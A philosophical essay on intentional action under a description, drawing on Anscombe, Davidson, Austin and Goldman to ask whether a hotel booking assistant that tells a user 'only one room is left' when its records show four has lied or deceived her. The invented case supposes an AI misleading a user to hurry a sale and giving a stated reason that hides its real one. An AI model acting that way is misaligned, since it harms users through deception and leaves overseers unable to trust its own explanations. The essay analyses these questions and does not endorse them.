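# Intentional action under a description, and what an AI system does on purpose

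## One output and its several true descriptions

In the philosophy of action, to act intentionally is to do something on purpose. A single piece of behaviour can fit many true descriptions, and a person may do it on purpose under one description but not under another. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson made this point central to the field in the mid-twentieth century. They were writing about human beings, but the same issue now arises with language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, because people ask whether such a program lied to them or deceived them, and both words imply that it acted on purpose.

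The discussion uses one invented case throughout. A hotel runs a booking assistant on a language model. A user asks about a room for Friday. The assistant checks the hotel's records, which show "4 rooms left", all at the price on the user's screen. It then writes, "Only one room is left at this price." The user believes this and books at once. If she had kept looking, she would have found and booked a cheaper hotel nearby.

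We can describe what the assistant did in at least seven ways. The first description requires only that the program ran, and each of the others requires some further fact to be true.

| Description of what the assistant did | What makes it true |
|---|---|
| Emitted a string of tokens (a token is a piece of text that a language model outputs) | The program ran and produced output |
| Wrote an English sentence | The string fits the vocabulary and grammar of English |
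| Asserted that one room was left | In this exchange, the sentence counts as putting a claim forward as true |
| Gave the user the belief that one room was left | She read the sentence and believed it |
| Misled the user | Her belief was false |
| Secured the booking | She booked because of what she believed |
| Cost the user money | A cheaper hotel had a room, and she would have taken it |

From here on, a "description" is a true way of saying what someone or something did. Philosophers would challenge the row about asserting first. It rests only on ordinary usage, and Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, denies that language models assert anything. Frankish takes the agent to be a physical running copy of the model. He sets aside the abstract model (GPT-4 considered as a design, for example) because he holds that abstract things have no causal powers of their own.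 He also leaves room for a finer division in which each chat session has its own short-lived agent. For the booking example, it is enough to take "the assistant" to mean the running copy that answered this user.

In a second case, only one fact differs. The hotel still has four rooms free at this price, but the records show "1 room left" because three cancellations have not reached them. The assistant writes the same sentence as before. The user believes it, books, and misses the cheaper hotel.

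Every row of the table stays true in this stale-record variant, and the user ends up with the same false belief and the same bill. Yet it would be odd to say that the assistant misled her on purpose, and a complaint would more sensibly go to whoever maintains the records. The assistant's sentence matches the information it had in the variant but conflicts with it in the original case. That difference does not by itself prove that the assistant misled her on purpose in the original case, since a wrong number can also come from a plain error or from habit. Hotel websites often say that only one room is left, and a model that has learned from such text may reproduce the line. But the variant does show that intent can't be inferred from the harm or from the wording of the output.

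### Token by token

A language model does not produce its sentence in one piece. It takes all the text so far as a sequence of tokens, each of them a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A selection routine picks a token, often though not always the likeliest, and appends it to the text. The model then runs again on the lengthened text, and the loop goes on until it produces a marker that ends the answer. If *c* is the input and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product of such steps:

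P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ | *c*) = P(*x*₁ | *c*) × P(*x*₂ | *c*, *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *c*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

In the booking example, *c* holds the hotel's instructions to the assistant, the conversation, and the line "4 rooms left", which the surrounding software added after the look-up. A chatbot "remembers" a conversation in much the same way. Frankish describes how the interface stores the chat history and feeds all of it, up to a limit, back to the model with each new message. So the record and the user's question both reach the model as text to continue.

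Suppose the answer so far is "Only" and the model gives "one" a probability of 0.6 and "four" a probability of 0.2. The routine picks "one", and at that step the answer becomes false. Training set those probabilities, first by having the model predict enormous amounts of human text and then, in the models Frankish discusses, by using feedback from human testers. Many current models also write out their working before they answer, using the same loop.

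The mechanism in the top row of the table does not show whether the rows below it are real descriptions or only a manner of speaking. Frankish points out that human utterances also come from neural mechanisms of some sort, and a complete account of a clerk's nerves and throat muscles would not prove that the clerk had told the customer nothing. But a loop that picks likely tokens could run inside a system that aims to fill the hotel or inside one with no aims, and the description of the loop would be the same in both cases.

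### One event and the word "intentionally"

The assistant's answer is an event, meaning a particular happening. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* gives the example of Rob's drinking a strong espresso at noon. If the assistant sends the same sentence to a thousand users, that makes a thousand events of one kind, and perhaps only some of them mislead anybody. Events also differ from objects, which exist rather than occur, and from facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002) illustrates the difference from facts with Caesar's death, which took place in Rome in 44 BCE, whereas the fact that Caesar died is no more a fact in Rome than anywhere else.

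Events, like objects, can be described in more than one way. Brutus stabbed Caesar. He also killed him, and in doing so killed the last Roman dictator. Anscombe and Davidson hold that these phrases describe one event, much as "the author" and "the woman next door" may describe one person. Other philosophers hold that the stabbing and the killing are separate events. The puzzle about purpose requires only that Brutus did all these things, which both sides accept.

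For most statements about an event, the choice of description doesn't affect whether the statement is true. If the user read the assistant's message at noon, and that message made her miss a cheaper room, then at noon she read the message that made her miss a cheaper room, even if she didn't know it had that effect.

In some sentences, exchanging two names or descriptions of the same thing can turn a true sentence into a false one. Philosophers call the position where this happens an intensional context (spelled with an *s*). In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs*, you admire Mark Twain but not Samuel Clemens, your pesky neighbour, because you have no idea that Sam next door is the famous writer. Replacing "Mark Twain" with "Samuel Clemens" in "you admire Mark Twain" makes the sentence false, although both names belong to the same man.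 By contrast, "you live next door to Mark Twain" is true whether or not you know it.

"Intentionally" creates a context of this sort. Davidson made the point, following Anscombe, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* explains that the same deed can be intentional under one description but not another. This makes sense if acting on purpose has to do with what the agent wants and believes. Beliefs and desires, as Frankish notes, concern a state of affairs conceived in a certain way, and an agent can think of what it is doing as answering a question without thinking of it as costing somebody money.

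An output is *intentional under a description* when the system did on purpose what the description says it did. "The assistant intentionally wrote an English sentence" could be true while "the assistant intentionally misled the user" is false, even if the writing and the misleading were the same event. An *intent verdict* is a judgement that an output was, or was not, intentional under a stated description, so "the assistant did it intentionally" is not an intent verdict until somebody says what "it" was.

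### In saying and by saying

The rows of the table differ in kind, and the usual way of sorting them comes from J. L. Austin, the Oxford philosopher who began the study of speech acts. In *How To Do Things with Words*, Austin separated the act of saying something (the locutionary act) from what a speaker does *in* saying it (the illocutionary act) and what a speaker does *by* saying it (the perlocutionary act). In his example, a man says "Shoot her!" to another man. The speaker's locutionary act is uttering words with a certain meaning and referring to a certain woman. His illocutionary act is urging or ordering the other man to shoot. If the other man is won over, the speaker has also performed the perlocutionary act of persuading him.

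Austin distinguished three layers of saying something: making certain noises, uttering words that belong to a vocabulary and conform to a grammar, and using those words with a definite sense and reference. A monkey that makes a noise indistinguishable from "go" has not uttered the word. "Emitted a string of tokens" and "wrote an English sentence" correspond roughly to the first two layers. Whether a language model also uses its words with a meaning is part of the dispute over whether models assert anything.

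"Asserted that one room was left" describes an act the speaker performs in saying something, and the meaning of the words does not determine which act that is. Austin remarked that one can know what "It is going to charge" means, and which animal the speaker means, and still not know whether the speaker was giving a warning. He offered a rough test, which is that an act of this kind can be made explicit with a verb in the first person. "I warn you that" and "I argue that" are good English, but "I convince you that" is not. Asserting passes this test because a speaker can say "I state that one room is left," but misleading fails because "I mislead you that one room is left" does not make an act of this kind explicit.

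Austin lists misleading among the things speakers do by saying something, along with convincing, persuading and deterring. Giving the user a belief and securing her booking belong in the same category. Costing her money fits slightly less well, since Austin had in mind effects on people's feelings, thoughts and actions, and her loss is a result of her action.

The step from writing the sentence to asserting thus differs in kind from the step from asserting to producing belief. Austin insisted that the illocutionary act is not a consequence of the locutionary act. Given the conventions in force when somebody asks a hotel about its rooms, issuing the sentence *is* asserting, provided that the other party takes it that way. The user's belief is a consequence in the full sense, and it might not have come about, because she could have dismissed the sentence as sales talk. Frankish gives the contrast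 from the speaker's side, observing that I can make it the case that I have advised you, but I have to wait to see whether I have convinced you.

Effects of this sort can occur without anyone aiming at them. Austin warned that a speaker may intend an effect that never occurs, and that an effect may occur that the speaker did not intend, or intended to prevent. Ball, in *Speech Acts, Actions, and Events*, gives the case of someone whose arguments are so poor that they convince the audience of the opposite. He compares perlocutionary acts to homicide, which includes manslaughter, rather than to murder, which does not. "Misled", like "killed", does not imply a purpose, so "misled the user" can be true in the stale-record variant although nothing in the case suggests a purpose to mislead.

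### Lie, deception or neither

The table leaves out "lied" and "deceived" because using either word would already answer that question. Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* defines deception roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. On that definition, the assistant deceived the user only if its output was intentional under a description such as "gave the user a false belief". The stale-record variant does not meet this condition, because the belief looked true on all the information the assistant had. In the original case, the line "4 rooms left" in the input makes deception possible but does not establish it.

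Lying depends on other rows of the table. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, it has no universally accepted definition, and the dictionary's definition, a false statement made with the intention to deceive, faces numerous problems. Carson finds that reasonable definitions agree that a liar must make a statement he believes to be false, or at least does not believe to be true. A charge of lying therefore requires an assertion and some fact about what the assistant believed about the rooms. If the assistant in the stale-record variant believed anything about them, it presumably believed what the records showed, in which case it did not lie.

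If a system with no beliefs could make statements, all of them, even the accurate ones, would meet Carson's second alternative, "does not believe to be true". Meeting this condition would not by itself make them lies, because it is necessary but not sufficient. But a critic who calls the assistant a liar needs to explain what it believes as well as what it aims to do.

One of the two charges can hold without the other. If the assistant's output was intentional as the writing of a sentence and under no description further down the table, the assistant was more like a faulty departure board than a dishonest clerk, though the user's loss is just as real and the hotel may still owe her for it. If the output was also intentional as an assertion, and the assistant believed that four rooms were left, it meets Carson's condition for a lie, but whether it *was* a lie may depend on whether lying requires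 an aim to deceive. If the output was intentional under "gave the user a false belief", it was a deception by Carson's definition, whatever we decide about assertion. To judge the booking example, we therefore need to know which of these descriptions, if any, the output was intentional under, and what evidence could settle this.

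## One action under many descriptions: Anscombe and Davidson

Anscombe published a book on intention in 1957. Davidson took over her point about descriptions a few years later and built a different theory on it. They share the *one-action view*, on which the several descriptions pick out a single action, but they disagree about what makes that action intentional under some descriptions and not others. Anscombe thinks this depends on what the agent knows about what it is doing and the reasons it can give, while Davidson thinks it depends on what caused the action.

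### The question "Why?"

In §5 of *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) proposes that intentional actions are those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. If a man is sawing a plank, we can ask him why, and he may say that he needs a shelf. Anscombe saw that this account risks being circular, because "reason for acting" is hardly clearer than "intentional", so she instead collects the answers by which an agent can refuse the question.

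One such answer is "I did not know I was doing that" (§6). Suppose the plank is oak and belongs to Smith, and the saw squeaks. Then "sawing a plank", "sawing oak", "sawing one of Smith's planks" and "making the saw squeak" are all true descriptions of what the man is doing. He may know that he is sawing a plank and have no idea that it is Smith's. If asked why he is sawing Smith's plank, he can only say that he didn't know he was, and the question no longer applies, but if asked why he is sawing a plank, he can still give his answer about the shelf. Yet sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) gives the example of Oedipus, who struck a man intentionally and struck his father unintentionally, though there was only one event.

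An agent can also refuse the question if he knows what he is doing only because he noticed it, like a pedestrian who sees that he is setting off the traffic lights by crossing the road. He can refuse it for involuntary movements too. When a muscle jerks as you drop off to sleep, you know without looking that you moved, but you would have to investigate to find the cause.

Cases are harder when the agent also knows the cause. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" answers a "Why?" question, but being startled was not a reason for doing it. Anscombe calls this mental causality and distinguishes it from reasons, though she grants in §15 that the distinction is not always sharp, as in "I put it down because he told me to".

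The question "Why?" still applies when the answer is "For no particular reason" (§17). Someone who doodles during a phone call can give that answer, and the doodling is still intentional. But Anscombe argues in §20 that it couldn't be the only answer anyone ever gave. If people never did one thing for the sake of another, there would be no such question and no such thing as intentional action.

### The man at the pump

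Anscombe's main example begins in §23. A man is working a hand pump to fill the tank that supplies a house with drinking water. Somebody has poisoned the source. The man knows this and wants the people in the house to die. Asked why he is moving his arm up and down, he says he is operating the pump. He is operating it to replenish the water supply, and replenishing the supply to poison the people who drink from it. Meanwhile, his arm casts a moving shadow on a rock.

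Anscombe calls this series of descriptions the A–D order: moving his arm, operating the pump, replenishing the supply and poisoning the inhabitants. She concludes in §26 that these are four descriptions of one action, each related to the next as means to end. He operates the pump with the intention of replenishing the supply, and under each of the first three descriptions he acts with the intention of poisoning the inhabitants. Casting the shadow is not part of the series because, although he may know he is casting it, he isn't moving his arm in order to cast it.

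If we press the question further, he might say he wants these people dead so that better ones will come to power. That answer gives a future aim and no longer describes anything he is doing at the pump. Anscombe holds that a person does one thing in order to bring about another only if he treats "But that won't happen" as incompatible with his having that intention (§22). If the man agreed that a filter was removing all the poison but kept pumping, he could no longer claim to be pumping in order to poison anybody.

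The man can act intentionally without reciting the steps to himself. In §42 Anscombe remarks on the absurdity of setting out practical reasoning in full, and explains that doing so is meant to describe an order, not a psychological process. Writing out its working before it answers is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a language model to act intentionally.

In §25 Anscombe changes the man's attitude. He still knows about the poison, but he says, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job of pumping." He gives no reason for poisoning anyone, so by her criterion he is not poisoning them intentionally, although he knows that he is doing it. He may still be greatly to blame. On her account, then, knowing that you are doing something is necessary for doing it intentionally, but not sufficient. She also asks whether a man can determine his intentions just by stating them. His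 answer has to fit the other facts, so nobody should believe him if he had no job at the house and turned up with a pump handle on the day of the poisoning.

In a later essay, *Under a Description* (1979), Anscombe held that the phrase "under a description" qualifies what we say about an action. It does not introduce an extra object, a pumping-under-a-description, besides the pumping. It works like "as a judge" in "she earns a good deal as a judge and very little as a landlord", where one woman earns both sums. When people asked which action had all these descriptions, Anscombe thought the proper reply was to give any one of the descriptions.

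Wiseman, in *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Intention*, quotes Anscombe's remark that the many descriptions of one action are not "a philosophical thesis at all". Wiseman takes this as a warning against reading *Intention* as the rough draft of a theory that later writers had to finish. She places the book among Anscombe's disputes at the time, including her opposition to Oxford's honorary degree for Harry Truman. On this reading, Anscombe wanted to recover a use of the question "What is she doing?" that moral philosophers had lost sight of. If somebody signs an order to drop a bomb, we can truly describe him as writing his name or blunting his pen, but these descriptions leave out what he has to answer for. Saying that an AI system "only emitted tokens" may leave out as much.

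### Knowing without looking

An agent that answers "Why?" knows what it is intentionally doing without observing itself. Anscombe calls this *practical knowledge*. For example, I can say that I am writing a letter without looking at my hand to find out (§28).

In §32 of *Intention*, Anscombe compares an agent's knowledge of its own intentional action to a shopping list. A man goes round a shop with the list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up word for word the same, but they differ in how a mistake is corrected. If the shopper's list says butter and his basket holds margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he corrects it by going back for butter. If the detective has written "butter" for that same basket, the mistake is in his list, and he corrects the word.

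In §45, Anscombe considers someone who directs a building project without seeing it. He knows what the workers are doing because he gave the orders, but it is unclear what he knows if they don't carry them out. Many readers have concluded that an agent knows only what it intends, or what it is trying to do. Ozaltun (2016) rejects this weaker claim and defends the thesis in its "original unapologetic form", as knowledge of what actually happens. Which view is right matters for a chatbot, because it never sees the screen where its words appear.

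Anscombe does not think that "intentional" names an extra ingredient present in the action at the time (§19). On her view, an engineer who found a component that became active whenever a model was about to mislead someone would not have found the intention. She also does not restrict intention to creatures that can talk. She writes about intention in animals in §47, and we naturally describe a cat as crouching in order to catch a bird. So the agent need not be able to answer the "Why?" question aloud, although with an animal we have to find the order of means and ends in its behaviour.

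### The light switch and the prowler

Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) collects the papers in which he developed his own view. In the earliest, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), a man flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson holds that the man did one thing, which has four descriptions.

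His reason for flipping the switch was that he wanted to turn on the light. That was not his reason for alerting the prowler, even though Davidson counts the two as one event. So "his reason for", like "intentionally", creates an intensional context, and a reason explains an action only under some descriptions.

Davidson builds this into his definition of a *primary reason*, which consists of a "pro attitude" towards actions with a certain property and a belief that this action, under the description in question, has that property. He uses "pro attitude" to cover desires, moral views, a sense of duty and passing urges. He allows that a man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing. In the light-switch example, the man favours actions that turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch is one of them. He has no belief about alerting prowlers,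 so he has no primary reason for what he did under that description.

### Spilled coffee and the man behind the arras

"Agency" (1971) asks the wider question of how a person's actions differ from things that merely happen to him. Davidson imagines three ways of spilling coffee. In the first, I spill it on purpose. In the second, I empty the cup on purpose, thinking it holds tea. In the third, you jiggle my hand. Spilling the coffee is my action in the first two cases but not in the third, and I spill the coffee intentionally only in the first.

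The mistaken spill is still my action because I intentionally emptied the cup, and that same event was a spilling of coffee. Davidson generalises this into the criterion that an event is a person's action if and only if he did it intentionally under *some* description. The criterion also explains why mistakes can be actions. Nobody can intentionally misread a sign, since misreading means failing at what one is trying to do, but a misreading is also a reading, and the reading is intentional.

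In Davidson's best-known illustration, Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the arras (a wall hanging) but does not intentionally kill Polonius. Polonius is the man behind the arras, so there is only one killing. If we tried to sort actions into intentional and unintentional ones, Hamlet's would go into both groups. We can still sort events into actions and non-actions, because whether an event was Hamlet's action doesn't depend on how we describe it.

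Davidson concludes from this that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature". His example is a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. Once she has moved her hand in a way that causes his death, she doesn't have to do anything more to kill him. Killing him is the same action as moving her hand, described in terms of what it caused. In a note added in 1979, Davidson conceded that the quoted sentence is misleading out of context, because moving the earth sounds like doing more than moving one's body, and he argues that it is not.

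Davidson credits Anscombe with the point that the many descriptions apply to a single action. Wiseman denies that Anscombe made the more specific claim that this action is a movement of the body. There is a large separate literature on how many actions there are, but someone who rejects Davidson's count can still find the criterion of agency useful.

A booking assistant has no arm to move, but Davidson uses "bodily movement" broadly enough to include standing still, deciding and computing, and the assistant's nearest counterpart is emitting tokens. Not knowing how it emits them need not disqualify it. People tying their shoelaces can describe their finger movements only as whatever movements the tying requires, and Davidson thinks this trivial description is enough. So if the assistant acts at all, it may never do more than emit tokens. This would not count against the other rows of the table,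 because in the same sense Hamlet never did more than move his arm.

### Are reasons causes?

When Davidson wrote his 1963 paper, many philosophers held that a reason could not be a cause of the action it explains. He lists Anscombe's *Intention* among the works he opposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy qualifies this classification because she did not clearly hold every thesis he attacks. But according to *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, she rejected the causal theory of action in that book and again in a 1983 paper.

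Davidson's argument depends on the fact that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not because of that reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry goes to Gus the Barber. He wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes Gus sells it. Both pairs of attitudes make the trip reasonable, but we can suppose that he went only for the haircut. Davidson says the difference is that the first pair caused him to go and the second didn't. He challenges anyone who disagrees to explain the difference in another way.

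A. I. Melden, one of Davidson's opponents, argued that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, whereas wanting to signal a turn is not logically distinct from signalling it intentionally. Davidson replied that logical connections hold between descriptions rather than between events. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic alone, but the cause and the fire are still separate events.

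H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré objected that causation requires general laws, and that no law leads from a given reason to a given action. Davidson agrees that there is no such law. He imagines a hurricane, reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times*, that causes a catastrophe, reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law connecting events reported on page 5 with events reported on page 13. Some law does cover the two events, but it describes them using other concepts. Similarly, the laws behind an action may be stated in terms of neurology or physics, without mentioning reasons. The same reply applies to language models, since a complete mathematical account of the network would not mention reasons either but could still describe how reasons produced the output.

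Others pointed out that we know our own reasons without gathering evidence, which is not how we usually learn about causes. Davidson answers that we sometimes get our reasons wrong. Suppose you poison Charles, who is in pain. You want to spare him the pain, and you also want him out of the way. You may sincerely believe that you acted from mercy when you actually did it because you wanted him out of the way.

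Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, offer one non-causal reply to Davidson's challenge, which appeals to what the agent would have done in other circumstances. For example, Mary ate asparagus that was both delicious and healthy. If she would still have eaten it had it tasted dull, but not had it been unhealthy, then she ate it for her health. On their view, these facts depend on the purposes that make up the action, not on causes inside her. The disagreement with Davidson remains, but it matters less in practice, because both sides would want to know what the agent does when one of its possible reasons is absent.

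### The climber

Davidson himself found the worst problem for his theory. In "Freedom to Act" (1973), a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his hands shake and the rope slips. His attitudes made letting go reasonable, and they caused him to let go, but he didn't do it intentionally. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*, in which the right mental states produce the right result in the wrong way.

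The causal route can also go wrong outside the agent. In a case Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses by a long way, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man fired intentionally, and his shot caused the death he wanted, but he does not seem to have killed the victim intentionally.

The case of the pigs looks easier, because we can require events to follow the agent's plan at least roughly, and his plan did not include the pigs. For the climber, some philosophers require that the intention be the immediate cause of the movement. Others require that the movement be sensitive to information. A climber who was letting go on purpose would change his grip if the rope turned out to be sticky, but a trembling climber would not. Harry Frankfurt objected to looking only at what comes before the action, and held that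 in genuine action something guides the movement as it happens. Davidson continued to hold that reasons are causes, but he despaired of spelling out how they must cause an action for it to be intentional, and gave up hope of a complete definition of intentional action in those terms.

A language model could produce a case much like that of the climber. Suppose the booking assistant writes out its working and notes that the line "Only one room is left" would secure the booking, though four rooms are left. It doesn't decide to use the line, but having written it in the working makes the same words more likely to appear in the answer, and they do. Even if we grant that the working expressed a want and a belief, and that these caused the sentence, the assistant did not write the sentence *for* that reason. To rule out such a case, we would need to know whether the assistant chose the words or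 produced them only because they had appeared a moment earlier.

### The carbon copies

Anscombe and Davidson also disagree about self-knowledge. Anscombe's account requires an agent to know what it is doing under every description under which the action is intentional, while Davidson requires this only for *some* description. His example is a man trying to make ten carbon copies as he writes. The man can't tell whether the impression is reaching the bottom sheet, so he may be making ten copies intentionally without knowing it. About the copies, he knows only that he is trying to make ten, but he also knows that he is writing, which meets Davidson's requirement.

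A defender of Anscombe can reply in two ways. One is to insist that the man knows he is making ten copies, since he is in the middle of doing it and can say so without lifting the sheets. That is hard to believe if he has serious doubts about the tenth. The other is to deny that he intentionally makes ten copies, and say that he intentionally presses hard in order to make them but only hopes they will come out. But if all ten are legible, most of us would say that he made them on purpose. I think the example counts against a strict knowledge requirement for results at the edge of an agent's control, but much less against the requirement for what the agent is doing in the meantime.

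### Two tests for the booking assistant

We can use a test from Anscombe to decide whether the assistant's output is intentional under a description. It is if the question "Why are you doing that?" applies when the description replaces "that". For the question to apply, the assistant must know, without observing its own output, that it is doing what the description says. Its true answer must also give a reason or say that it has no particular reason.

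Suppose the assistant's true answers in the original case are that it is writing the sentence to tell the user that one room is left, telling her this to make her believe it, and making her believe it to secure the booking. These descriptions then form an A–D order like the one at the pump. "Misled the user" belongs with them if the assistant also has an answer to "Why are you giving her a false number?", for example that the true number wouldn't hurry her. If its true answer is that the hotel told it to end every message with that line, it is closer to the man who was only doing his job. "Cost the user money" does not belong with them, because the assistant had no information about the cheaper hotel. In the stale-record variant, "misled the user" does not belong either, since the assistant did not know the number was false.

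To apply this test, we would need to know whether the model used the line "4 rooms left" in writing its answer, since a line can be in the input without affecting the output. We would also need to know where the model's account of itself comes from. If the user later asks, "Why did you tell me that?", the model can compose a plausible reason from the stored conversation. That puts it in the detective's position, and a different model could write the same explanation from the same transcript. Practical knowledge would require something more like the shopper's list, which is already there when the model writes the sentence and which the model uses to correct it. If the model writes "one" where it was going to write "four", it matters whether it then changes the number or explains why "one" was right.

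On Davidson's account, the output is the assistant's action if it was intentional under at least one description. It is intentional under a *particular* description if the assistant had a pro attitude towards actions with some property, believed that its output, so described, had that property, and produced the output because of this attitude and belief, by a non-deviant route.

In the original case, "misled the user" passes if the assistant favoured whatever would secure the booking, believed that giving her a false number would do so, and wrote the sentence for that reason. It fails if the assistant wrote the sentence only because hotel websites often contain it. The stale-record variant resembles Hamlet's mistake. If the assistant intentionally told the user what the records showed, then misleading her was its action, though not an intentional one. In a counterpart to the jiggled hand,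 the model produces "Four rooms are left" and a fault in the website changes the number before it reaches the screen. The user is just as badly informed, but the assistant did not mislead her.

This test depends on whether the model has states that work as a goal and as a belief about the rooms, and whether those states help cause the sentence. An investigator could change the record to one room, or remove the instruction to fill the hotel, and see whether the answer changes. A change would show that the record or the instruction mattered but, as the climber's case illustrates, not how it mattered. Showing how also requires evidence about what happens between the input and the answer.

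The two tests can give different results for the same output. The assistant can't see whether the user believes what it wrote, so "gave the user the belief that one room was left" is like the case of the tenth carbon copy. Davidson can count giving her that belief as intentional as long as the assistant was aiming at it, while a strict reading of Anscombe allows only that the assistant wrote the sentence in order to produce the belief.

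The gap is wider if a model is wrong about its own reasons. Suppose its working mentions only the wish to be helpful, and it gives the same reason whenever anyone asks, but the false number disappears when the investigator removes the goal of filling the hotel. Davidson's account allows for this case, because the man who poisoned Charles could also be wrong about his motive. On that account, the assistant may have hurried the user intentionally, provided it believed the false number would help secure the booking, and the goal and belief caused the action in the right way. On Anscombe's account, if the assistant did not know it was hurrying her, the question "Why are you hurrying her?" has no application.

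## Many actions at once: Goldman's view and the dispute over counting

Alvin Goldman rejected the one-action view in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970). On his *many-actions view*, an assistant that misleads somebody by writing a sentence performs two actions. He takes an action to be an agent exemplifying a property at a time. Ulatowski (2008), in *How Many Theories of Act Individuation Are There?*, quotes the resulting criterion, by which two apparent actions are one exactly when they share the same agent, property and time. Writing a sentence and misleading somebody are different properties, since many sentences mislead nobody. The seven rows of the booking table therefore describe seven actions on Goldman's view.

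Goldman makes this less strange with a comparison in *Action and Crime* (1994). Suppose a sheet of paper is white and square. Its whiteness is distinct from the sheet itself, from whiteness in general, which many things share, and from the sheet's squareness, even though there is only one sheet. Goldman thinks actions are items of this kind, each an instance of exactly one property. Other philosophers accept such items but allow one of them to be an instance of several properties, so what Goldman counts as several actions could be a single action. Goldman tries to rule this out.

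### Waking Smith and putting Jones to sleep

The arguments rely on Leibniz's law, which says that if *x* and *y* are the same thing, then whatever is true of *x* is true of *y*. *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004), a seminar handout on Goldman's book, gives his best-known case. John plays the piano, and by doing so he wakes Smith and puts Jones to sleep. His playing causes Smith to wake. But it seems false that his putting Jones to sleep causes Smith to wake, because Jones's falling asleep has nothing to do with it. If the playing has an effect that the putting-to-sleep lacks, they are two actions.

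Anscombe replied in "Under a Description", reprinted in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*, where she calls this the one argument of Goldman's that is "not merely frivolous". She discusses a version in which John pulls a trigger and kills Jim. It sounds bizarre to say that John's killing Jim caused the gun to go off. It also sounds bizarre to say that a man married his widow, even though he did marry the woman who later became his widow. In both sentences the speaker uses a description that became true only later. The oddness disappears if we say instead that the act that turned out to be the killing of Jim caused the gun to go off.

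Michael Moore, a legal philosopher on the one-action side, attributes the oddness to repetition. "The most discussed event of the decade caused a lot of discussion" is true but sounds silly. Goldman answers that "Smith woke up" repeats nothing in "John put Jones to sleep", and that Moore can't assume the odd sentence is true, because that is the point in dispute. This answers Moore well but Anscombe less well, since the piano example can also be paraphrased her way, as "what John did, which as it happened put Jones to sleep, also woke Smith". Naming an act by one of its effects suggests that this effect matters to what follows, much as "the lottery winner bought a yacht" suggests that the winnings paid for it.

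Goldman also argues that if two actions have different causes, they are different actions. John has been quarrelling with his wife, and when the phone rings he says "hello" much too loudly. His tension helped cause his saying "hello" loudly, but not his saying "hello", which he would have done anyway. A one-action theorist can reply that there was a single utterance with several aspects, and that the tension caused its loudness. Goldman responds that an aspect with its own causes is just what he calls an action. He is right that the explanation needs something finer than the whole utterance, but it doesn't follow that this is what people mean by "an action".

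A third argument concerns adverbs. A secret agent says openly that he has come for the garbage, which is the agreed signal, and so he secretly signals who he is. If the saying is the signalling, one act is both open and secret. This is a problem for Davidson, who treats most adverbial phrases as describing the event itself. Anscombe avoids it by tying the adverb to its verb. In her example, a man buys something with cash from a judge's brother as a way of bribing the judge. The buying is the bribing, but he does not bribe the judge with cash. She therefore rejects Davidson's theory of adverbs and still counts a single action.

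### "By" runs one way

The assistant misled the user by writing a sentence, but it did not write the sentence by misleading her. Also, no one does something by doing that same thing. Goldman concludes that "by" relates two different actions, because a relation that holds in only one direction can't hold between a thing and itself.

Anscombe replies that the US President is Commander-in-Chief by being President, and not the other way round, yet one man holds both positions. When Norvin Richards made a similar point about Gerald Ford, Goldman answered that he had never claimed there were two agents. He says that *being President* and *being the most powerful American* are still two states of affairs, and that actions are like these rather than like the man. The dispute has now moved from the logic of "by" to whether an action is more like a man or more like a man's being President.

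*By*, a manuscript from about 2018, uses a linguistic analysis to defend the one-action view in a different way. If a ship signals surrender by lowering its flag, "signal surrender" does not describe an event until somebody adds how the ship did it. The phrase works like a mathematical function that needs an input, and "by lowering the flag" supplies it. The event then has two descriptions, "lowering the flag" and "signalling surrender by lowering the flag". The asymmetry comes from the grammar, so it is no evidence of two events. However, the analysis implies that "signalled surrender" does not describe the event on its own, contrary to what Anscombe and Davidson assumed. "Misled the user" would be incomplete in the same way.

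### How one action generates another

If the writing and the misleading are two actions, Goldman has to explain why they are so closely related. He answers that one action *generates* another, and he distinguishes four ways this happens. The general examples below come from *Act individuation and basic acts*.

| Kind of generation | What it requires | General example | Booking example |
|---|---|---|---|
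| Causal | An effect of the lower action | By flipping a switch, someone turns on the light | By asserting that one room is left, the assistant gives the user that belief |
| Conventional | A rule or convention | By moving a chess piece, someone checkmates an opponent | By writing the sentence, the assistant asserts that one room is left |
| Simple | Some other fact | By jumping 18 feet, John outjumps Jim, who jumped 15 | By giving the user the belief, the assistant misleads her, because four rooms are left |
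| Augmentation | A fuller description | Someone goes for a run, and goes for a run at a certain speed | The assistant writes a sentence, and writes it at 10:00 |

Causal generation differs from causation. Flipping the switch causes the light to go on, but it does not cause the person's act of turning it on. In the booking example, the conventional link holds only if the assistant can make assertions at all. The simple link depends on how many rooms were free. If only one room had really been left, the assistant could have produced the same belief without misleading anyone.

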